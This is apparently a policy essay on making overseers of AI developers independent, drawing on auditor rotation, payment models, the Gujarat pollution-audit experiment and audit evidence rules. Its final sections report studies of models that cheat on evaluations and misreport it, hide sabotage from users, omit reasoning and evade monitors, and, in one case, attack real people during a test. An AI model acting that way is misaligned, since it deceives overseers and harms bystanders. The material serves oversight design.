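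Staff inside a developer can also rotate, for example between model lines. This would loosen their ties to a particular product team, but it wouldn't make them independent of their employer. A safety lead could still fear losing a bonus if a release slips.

### Rotating the AI tools

Tools seem the easiest thing to rotate because a new model may be available within weeks and no one has to change jobs. But models from different companies can share mistakes, so a new tool may miss many of the same faults as the old one. Suppose the old and new tools each miss 200 of 1,000 known faults. The table uses the similarity measure described earlier, on which 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones.

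| Similarity | Old tool's misses that the new one catches | Old tool's catches that the new one misses | Faults missed if both run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

In this example, replacing one tool with the other changes which faults are missed but never reduces the total, much as new audit firms add some topics and drop others. Running both tools reduces the total unless both miss exactly the same faults. Audits by two full teams are expensive, but a second AI search often costs little, so overseers should usually add a new tool and keep the old one.

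Keeping the old tool also preserves what the overseer has learned from testing it on planted faults, which is roughly what it misses. The overseer has to measure this again after every change to the tool. If the tool changes at the same time as the system under test, the overseer can't tell whether a better score reflects a safer system or a more lenient grader. Running the old and new tools on the same sample would separate the two explanations. Keeping the old tool is easier if it is an open-weight model, because the overseer can store a copy, while a developer can withdraw a model that runs on the developer's servers.

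Rules for rotating tools also need to define what counts as a new tool. The European Union counts an audit firm's years together with those of any firm it has merged with or acquired, so a client can't get around the limit by keeping the same auditors under another name. Similarly, the next version of a model should count as the same tool, even if it is far more capable. A different kind of check, such as reading randomly chosen transcripts without AI help, may bring a fresher view than a different company's model.

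### Rotating the evaluating organisation

Judging by Federsel's results, changing the whole organisation offers the best chance of a fresh look of the three options, but it also loses the most knowledge. A new evaluator has to arrange secure access, learn the developer's systems and build working tests, possibly while the developer is preparing its next release. If the handover takes four months and a new model appears every two months, the new evaluator may miss two releases or approve them in a hurry.

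The EU's Digital Services Act limits how long one organisation can audit a large online platform, but its ten-year limit is longer than most AI evaluators have existed. While evaluators are scarce, a shorter limit could push developers towards ones that aren't ready. Brundage and colleagues call for the number of audit providers to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, and suggest that organisations short of expertise could subcontract or form consortia.

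Joint evaluations with staggered terms would keep some knowledge in place. Two organisations could examine each developer together, each for four years, with one leaving every two years, so that one always knew the developer well while the other was newer. Three organisations would be enough if each could return after two years away. However, the Chinese evidence suggests that two years may be too short a break, and a longer one would take more organisations. The arrangement would also fail to bring a fresh view if all the organisations graded results with the same model.

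In 2006, Italy replaced auditors' three renewable three-year terms with a single nine-year appointment, so they no longer had to win reappointment. AI evaluators could also serve a single fixed term, perhaps of four years, which would remove the incentive to please a developer in the hope of renewal. This arrangement would work only if the developer couldn't end the contract early because it disliked the findings.

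European law also makes a departing audit firm give its successor access to certain earlier reports, including those it made to the company's audit committee. AI evaluators could hand over more, such as raw transcripts, planted faults and a list of unresolved concerns. The developer would have to agree to this in the original contract, because confidentiality terms might otherwise prevent the handover.

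### Moving between developers, evaluators and government

People already move between these organisations. Paul Christiano led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic, which had agreed to let the institute test its models. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the UK's AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before founding AVERI, which promotes AI auditing. None of these moves is evidence of biased judgement, but they could weaken independence in appearance.

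The argument for allowing such moves is strong. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about training and safeguarding the most capable models is confidential, and people learn it by working for a developer. An evaluator with no former insiders on staff would depend more on the developer's explanations. On DeAngelo's two factors, former insiders are probably much better at finding a breach, though they may be somewhat less willing to report it.

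That argument applies mainly to people who leave a developer to become overseers. When an evaluator leaves for a developer, the overseers lose expertise, and the hope of a job offer may already have made the evaluator's last few reviews more lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. The stricter period should probably apply to people going to work for a developer.

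European rules for inspectors of audit firms are a useful model for AI overseers who come from a developer. Inspectors must wait three years after leaving an employer before inspecting it, but they can inspect other firms in the meantime. Under a similar rule, a former OpenAI engineer could start testing Google's models immediately. The engineer would still need to sell any OpenAI shares, since their value could depend on how a rival's model fares. Three years may be longer than necessary for AI because the models someone worked on soon go out of date, although friendships and loyalties last longer. Christiano left OpenAI more than a year before the GPT-4 tests, so a one-year wait would not have affected his work on them.

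When evaluators leave to join a developer, penalising the organisations, as the SEC does, may work better than forbidding the move. If a developer hired someone who had led its evaluation within the past year, another evaluator would have to repeat the affected work at the developer's expense. The developer could still make the hire, but it would have to weigh the cost and the possible delay to its next release. Waiting a year would also give the person's former colleagues time to replace any secret tests that person knew about. The rule should cover those who lead evaluations or sign off the results but exempt junior staff, because young researchers might otherwise avoid evaluation work for fear of being unable to join a developer later.

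## Who should choose and pay the overseer?

Even when rules ban consulting and limit tenure, the audited firm pays the auditor, so a new auditor needs the client's fee as much as the last one did.

AI companies are now adopting the same arrangement. In December 2026 the White House published commitments from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent.

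### What audit committees can fix

A listed company's audit committee appoints the auditor and sets the fee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The company still pays the auditor, but its finance director can't dismiss the auditor or cut the fee.

Having a board's audit committee choose and pay the auditor works best when the committee wants accurate accounts. Directors have an incentive to want them because they answer to shareholders, whom a bad audit would hurt. That incentive is weaker in AI, because a developer's shareholders gain from an early release but would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model.

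The six companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Letting that committee choose the auditor would be better than leaving the choice to the executives who want to release the model, but it would not give the public a say.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

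Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The plants in the study hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The rules already included several safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years with a plant and allowing the regulator to decertify auditors for filing inaccurate reports.

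Even so, everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants outside the new scheme reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

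- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

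The pay formula measured the error for each pollutant as follows:

*error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings*

If an auditor reported 90 units, the back-check found 150 and the standard deviation was 100, the error was −0.6. The researchers averaged these errors separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because pay depended on accuracy, auditors gained nothing by exaggerating pollution.

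Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to make such a false report. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

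Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Their reports were more truthful under the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest auditors. This supports the view that rules can change auditors' behaviour. It is weaker evidence about unconscious bias, because an auditor who invents a reading presumably knows they are doing so.

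### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, auditors would be encouraged to skip measurements. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect in the second year.

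Higher profits probably don't explain much of the improvement. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but an auditor who had not been taking measurements would have had to spend about 26,000 more to do the job properly.

The fund's money came from the study, not the plants, so the experiment doesn't test a fund that relies on contributions from the companies being examined. Those companies might threaten to stop paying.

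Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second person can take the same reading at the same pipe. Some AI tests can be repeated too, such as a test of whether an agent disables its monitoring. A judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate is much harder to repeat. If the evaluator and the back-checker grade results with the same model, paying the evaluator for accuracy could reward it for repeating the model's mistakes, so the back-checker should use a different method.

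The rate of back-checks would also need to change. If each review has a 20% chance of a back-check, someone who carries out 15 reviews a year has a 96% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁵), while an AI evaluator with only four reviews a year has a 59% chance. Back-checking part of every AI review would make more sense than picking one review in five.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would have government set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to certify developers against them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In Hadfield's "regulatory markets", developers must pay for oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds accountable. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance",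 and the non-profit Fathom has turned that into model legislation.

Under Ball's proposal, described in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, certification would be optional and would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Fathom's proposal would give certified companies weaker protection, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. A court would presume that a certified company had met a heightened standard of care, but the other side could try to prove otherwise.

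Supporters argue that developers understand their systems better than legislators do, and that detailed rules written today would soon be outdated. Private verifiers can hire people who know the technology and can update their methods without waiting for a new law. Fathom also expects competition to improve those methods, and wants the government to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable.

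The FRONTIER Act is the main federal bill for IVOs. It was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The introduced version would have required the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by IVOs and, according to BillTrack50, overridden some state laws on transparency and auditing. PolicyRisk puts the revenue threshold for these developers at $5 billion and lists conflict-of-interest rules for the IVOs. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has backed the requirement for outside audits.

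Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as they stood on 4 December and notes that none would override stronger state laws. The table adds the two state measures that AI Frontiers describes.

| Measure | Who would check developers | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (US House) | Licensed IVOs | A federal regulator could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Not passed |
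| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | IVOs | Advanced models would need approval before release | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |
| SB 813 (California) | Private bodies accredited by the state attorney general | Developers that met the standards would have been shielded from tort liability | Failed in 2026 |
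| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved IVOs | Certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted in spring 2026 |

Virginia has also told a state commission to study the IVO model.

### The objection to letting developers choose

AI Frontiers objects that under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with high standards could lose customers to one with lower standards.

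Evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Auditors there competed for business, but their customers wanted a cheap report showing compliance, and many got one. Competition improves verification only if the buyer wants accurate results. The threat of losing a licence didn't solve the problem either. Gujarat's regulator could already decertify dishonest auditors, but it mostly treated their reports as a formality because it didn't trust them. A licensing body that regularly checked verifiers' work might do much better.

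A vague standard makes the choice of verifier more important. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, defined acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model passes. A developer that expected this could hire the more optimistic one without anyone having to falsify anything.

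### Would insurers be stricter?

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a reason to examine the developer carefully.

Suppose an insurance policy pays $1 billion after a disaster, and the true chance of one is 1% a year. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year. If its evaluator is too lenient and puts the chance at 0.2%, the insurer might charge only $2 million and lose an average of $8 million a year. An IVO that made the same mistake would still collect its fee, at least until it lost its licence.

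Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use an old example of combining inspection with insurance as a model for AI. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

Insurers can also have a reason to pay for safety measures that no single customer would fund. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. An insurer of most of the street gains from both. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise fund better safety tests and share them among its customers.

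In practice, many insurers don't want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether the safeguards they claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify such claims. CSIS is mainly discussing companies that use AI, and a law could force developers to show insurers more. But an insurer that relied on the developer's own account would depend on the developer for information as much as any other overseer.

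Very large disasters are a harder problem. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $5 billion disaster as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to demand a safeguard that would only reduce the damage from $50 billion to $5 billion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could raise more money by requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their investment if a defined catastrophe occurred.

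Trout (2024) proposes that the government provide the cover itself and charge each developer according to its risk, which would let it reward safer behaviour directly. Trout accepts that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, so the financial argument for cover does not hold for that risk. Compulsory insurance could be useful for accidents that an insurer can survive, but for the worst risks someone still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

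### Pooled funds, public assignment and government evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay evaluators on behalf of the developers. Each large company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would raise $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. If six companies joined, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute at £66 million.

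An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money and bring the founding members together. This would make the fund quick to set up, but a company unhappy with an evaluation could threaten to leave. If two of the six companies provided half the money, the fund's managers would have to take that threat seriously, though a compulsory levy would remove it.

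A public body could also assign evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would keep a list of qualified organisations for each type of risk. For each review, it would exclude any with a conflict of interest and choose one of the rest at random. Developers could object to an evaluator only for a stated reason, such as a security problem, and someone else would decide whether the objection was valid.

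The shortage of evaluators would limit how random the assignment could be. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the most capable AI systems employ only a few hundred people, and many specialise in one kind of risk. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks, a developer will soon know all of them. Random assignment would still help, because the developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with the next contract.

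The SAFE AI Act draft would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, including the developer's own staff. This may be practical because there are so few leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

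However, speed depends on staffing. The same document examines a framework that would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before a model's release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have little effect, and a developer could benefit from handing over information late. The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

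A government salary means the overseer no longer depends on a fee from the developer, but it doesn't remove the familiarity that comes from working in the developer's offices. It also adds political pressure. Ministers may want a national champion to release its model before a foreign rival does, or a government department may be waiting to buy the model.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
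|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer | Lenient evaluators win more work |
| Board committee hires one | Independent directors | Developer | Directors answer to shareholders |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Little reason to prevent losses above the policy limit |
| Pooled industry fund | Fund's managers | Developers together | Contributors may threaten to leave |
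| Public assignment | Public body | Developers, through a levy | Few qualified evaluators |
| Government evaluators | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Political pressure and staff shortages |

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a payment model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. That caution is reasonable, but public assignment with a fixed fee and back-checks looks like the best arrangement to try first, because it succeeded in one field experiment, in Gujarat, and the other arrangements have less evidence to support them. It could start with a single type of test at a few developers, which would also show whether the Gujarat results carry over to AI.

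### When access is the payment

Changing who pays evaluators won't be enough to make them independent if the developer still controls everything else they need. Many AI evaluators get some or all of their money from charities, but they still need developers to give them access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardise this access.

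Suppose a non-profit evaluator takes no money from developers and runs on a grant of $3 million a year. The donor supports it because it tests models before release. If the main developer it works with stops inviting it, the evaluator may lose the grant, along with staff who joined to do that work. The invitation is then worth as much to the evaluator as a large fee, although the developer pays it nothing. The evaluator loses that benefit if the relationship ends, just as an auditor loses the future profits it expected from a client.

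A developer can apply this pressure without withdrawing access completely. It can give a friendly evaluator three weeks with a model and a critical one three days. It can also vary how many queries each evaluator can run or which engineers answer their questions. Even computing credits that can be used only to test the overseen system give the developer influence if it can cancel them after a bad report.

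The remedy is to make it hard for a developer to take away evaluators' access to its models. A contract could cover every major model the developer releases over two years, with a minimum testing period and a fixed number of queries. The developer could end the contract early only for a serious breach, such as leaking confidential data, and an outside arbitrator would decide whether one had occurred. A pooled fund or public body could buy query credits and distribute them to evaluators, so that they would not have to ask the developer for more.

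Evaluators should also publish the terms of their access, including important requests that the developer refused. Readers could then see whether an evaluator's testing time shrank after a critical report. Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, and for penalties against companies that retaliate. These measures would help most when retaliation leaves a record. Retaliation is harder to prove when a developer simply stops inviting an evaluator, which is a reason to have someone else issue the invitations.

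### Overseers on the developer's payroll

A developer's own safety staff will always be paid by the company they check, but the developer can change who sets their pay and what it rewards. An independent board committee could approve the salary, bonus and any dismissal of the head of the safety team. The executive responsible for releasing the model should have no say in these decisions.

The Gujarat formula suggests basing bonuses on how accurate the overseer's findings turn out to be. Bonuses should not depend on release dates or sales. To measure accuracy, another team could, for example, hide known faults among a model's test results, then record how many of those faults and how many false alarms the overseer reported. Paying only for faults found would encourage exaggeration. Paying for agreement with a colleague's verdict would be little better, because both might be under the same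 pressure to approve the model.

Shares are more difficult because they can be worth far more than a salary. Suppose a safety lead holds $2 million in company shares, and delaying a model would cut the share price by 3%. Recommending the delay would cost that person $60,000. Shares also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but such a disaster is uncertain and may be years away, while a delay would lower the share price immediately.

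The developer could pay new safety staff in cash instead of shares, and let existing staff sell theirs on a fixed schedule that they can't change when a release is near. Employees of private companies often can't sell freely, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that the same restriction can leave outside evaluators holding shares in a former employer. Until safety staff can sell, the developer could at least have someone without a large holding make the final safety recommendation. If everyone qualified to make it owns shares, the board should get an outside second opinion before approving the release.

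## How do auditors test information supplied by the company they audit?

Even an auditor with a secure fee and no consulting work to lose relies on records that the company's staff produced. Auditing deals with this dependence mainly through rules of evidence, which specify what an auditor must check before accepting a figure. Unlike bans on consulting or limits on tenure, these rules mainly help auditors find a breach.

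### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors of US-listed companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence. It generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves ranks above evidence they get indirectly, and original documents rank above copies. Collecting more of the same weak evidence can't make up for its poor quality, so an auditor who doubts a sales figure gains little from a second spreadsheet by the same sales manager.

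Auditors still need the company's information, because nobody else holds most of it. Before relying on it, they must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it that way. To check accuracy, an auditor can pick entries from the company's list of unpaid bills and compare them with the invoices, but this won't reveal a bill missing from the list. To check completeness, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the warehouse's delivery records, and look for each delivery on the list.

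A newer paragraph covers electronic documents, such as a PDF bank statement, that a company received from outsiders and then passed to its auditor. The auditor must learn where the document came from and test either whether the company altered it or the controls over its handling. The PCAOB (2025) applies this rule to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

An auditor who watches employees count stock learns only what happened at that moment, and the employees may count more carefully because the auditor is there. Asking employees about a control is not enough on its own to show that it works. Reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff carried out, is a stronger method. The standard also requires more persuasive evidence for an expert's work if the company can influence the expert's judgement, as a developer could with most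 of its engineers.

### Asking the bank directly

The best-known way to get outside evidence is confirmation, in which the auditor asks a bank, customer or other third party to verify a company's claim. In 2023, the PCAOB adopted a new confirmation standard to replace one written about three decades earlier. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*, the main addition was a requirement covering cash held by third parties, which most auditors already confirmed.

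Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends each request directly to the outside party and receives the reply the same way. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to resend it directly to the auditor. A reply that comes from an unexpected address or lacks a signature may mean that someone intercepted the request. The auditor must also consider whether the outside party has a reason to give a false answer.

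The wording of the request also affects how reliable the evidence is. An auditor can state a balance and ask the bank to agree, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give more reliable evidence because the bank can't simply approve the company's figure, but fewer recipients may reply. Some requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. These provide much weaker evidence, since silence might mean that nobody read the letter, and auditors can't rely on them alone.

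The auditor can also look up a cash balance directly in the bank's records, for example on the bank's secure website. The auditor may send and receive messages through an electronic service, but not if the company can override that service's controls.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's leading share index. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that documents suggesting otherwise were false. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later.

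EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, a bank in Singapore, whether the bank held large sums for Wirecard, and instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even very thorough audits may not uncover such a fraud.

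That defence has some merit, because several people working together can forge a convincing set of papers. But auditors use direct confirmation to guard against forged papers. The PCAOB's standards did not govern Wirecard's audit, but under international standards auditors already had to keep control of their confirmation requests. A new audit firm paid from a public fund would have made the same mistake if it had accepted the same screenshots.

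### The ban on misleading auditors

In the US, Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also makes it illegal for a company's officers or directors, or anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC, which enforces the ban, gives examples of improper influence that include offering an auditor a future job, supplying a misleading legal analysis and trying to have a partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting. Enron asked Andersen to remove Carl Bass from his oversight role a year before this law.

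Section 303 increases the penalties for lying to an auditor, but it doesn't help the auditor recognise a lie. A similar law for AI could ban developers from giving evaluators a different version of a model from the one they plan to release, or from training a model to recognise and pass a particular evaluator's tests.

### AI tools in financial audits

Auditors increasingly use AI to examine the evidence they collect. KPMG has a tool that scores millions of transactions and flags unusual ones, and Deloitte uses AI to review board minutes and complicated contracts, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). A tool that checks every transaction avoids the risk that a sample will miss a fraudulent one, but the auditor then depends on the tool to detect fraud.

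The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest British audit firms approve and monitor their automated tools, including some that use AI. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six tested whether a tool worked as intended before using it, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms generally tracked only the more widely used tools, mainly to count the teams using them, typically for licensing.

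Other gaps made the missing measurements more serious. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval forms, although others covered them in training. Some older tools had never gone through the formal approval process. Firms typically reapproved a tool only after it changed, and just one required reapproval at least every three years. But an unchanged tool can become less reliable if clients start recording their transactions differently.

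The FRC collected its information in 2024, when the firms were still adapting their processes to AI. It left generative AI out of its definition of audit tools because firms were using it only for tasks such as chatbots. The lack of measurement doesn't mean that the tools made audits worse. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes the FRC's later guidance on generative and agentic AI, under which firms and the individuals in charge of audits remain accountable for the results.

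AI overseers could easily repeat the firms' mistake. An evaluator may know that 90% of its staff use a transcript-search tool without knowing whether the tool helps them find more faults. To find out, the evaluator has to test the tool on transcripts whose faults are already known.

### Building evidence rules for AI overseers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a coding agent deletes files without permission when a developer's staff use it. The developer has logs of 20,000 sessions and offers a summary written by its own model.

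The evaluator should read the raw logs before the summary, because otherwise the summary will shape what the evaluator looks for. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, gives an example. The graders had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. Based on the model's own descriptions, peralice suspected a bug in the graders. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, which showed that the graders were right.

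Raw logs can be incomplete, so the evaluator needs something to check them against, like the warehouse's delivery records. It could arrange 300 ordinary sessions during the month, using accounts that the developer's logging staff can't tell apart from the rest, and then look for them in the log. If the log omitted 1% of sessions at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 was missing. This test would not catch someone who deleted only the embarrassing sessions. To detect such deletions, the evaluator could compare the log with a record that a different team keeps, such as the computing time charged for each session.

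Next, the evaluator should choose which sessions to read. A random sample of 400 would support an estimate for all 20,000, provided the developer hands over the full log before learning which sessions the evaluator has picked. The evaluator can also read sessions that look suspicious, but should count them separately. Under AS 1105, auditors likewise may not project results from specially selected items onto the rest.

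Planted faults show how much a search misses. Suppose the evaluator adds 50 sessions in which the agent deletes files without permission, then runs a search tool over the whole log. The tool finds 40 of the 50, along with 16 real cases.

*estimated real cases = real cases found ÷ share of planted faults found = 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20*

The tool has therefore probably missed about four real cases. With only 50 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, which would put the total number of real cases between 18 and 24. The estimate also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. People tend to plant obvious faults, so the true number missed may well be higher.

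The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already uses known answers in this way. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an AI monitor that AISI built to detect models breaking the rules of cybersecurity tests. AISI tried the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, so it could estimate how often the monitor missed cheating, and it treated the monitor's counts as a minimum. AISI has also run an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose.

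Finally, the evaluator should redo a share of the work without the overseen system, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Suppose the developer's model has labelled 2,000 of the sessions as harmless or harmful. People relabel a random 200 without seeing the model's answers and disagree with it on 12. In ten of those, the model had labelled a harmful session harmless. If its mistakes were equally likely to go either way, ten or more of the 12 would be lenient only about 2% of the time. Assuming the people are right, the model has wrongly cleared about 100 of the 2,000 sessions. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because random errors partly cancel out in the total count of harmful sessions, while lenient errors make that count too low.

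The evaluation software also needs protection. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and help with the infrastructure that tested those same models. A fault a model introduced there could spoil every later result, including the count of planted faults.

AI overseers can confirm some claims about a model with outsiders. A cloud company can report how much computing power a developer rented, and a business customer can say whether it received the model before testing had finished. But several large cloud companies have invested in the developers they serve, so the PCAOB's question of whether an outside party has a reason to answer falsely applies to them too.

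### Evidence that comes from the model itself

A cloud company can't tell an evaluator why a model did something. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and examined the evidence that overseers use to answer such questions. They identified five sources: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. An auditor would count all five sources as company evidence, since they come from the model or from how the developer built it.

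The model's own account is the weakest of these. Every model in AISI's study of cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but their accounts would still leave the overseer just as badly informed.

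*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between answers and actions. It studied an incident during an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated versions of the test, the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so an evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have been reassured.

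The reasoning a model writes while it works through a task can reveal more than the finished work. AISI compared this reasoning with what models told users in tests where a model continued earlier sabotage. In 65% of cases, Claude Mythos Preview discussed sabotage in its reasoning but presented its work as benign, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to the reasoning.

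Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. In the cheating study, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and one model rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions in question. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to. They are also better at getting past a monitor that sees only their actions, although monitors still catch many attempts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

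These tests show what models can do when instructed, but they don't measure how often models hide things in ordinary use. Even so, an overseer can't rely on a clean reasoning transcript the way an auditor relies on a letter from a bank.

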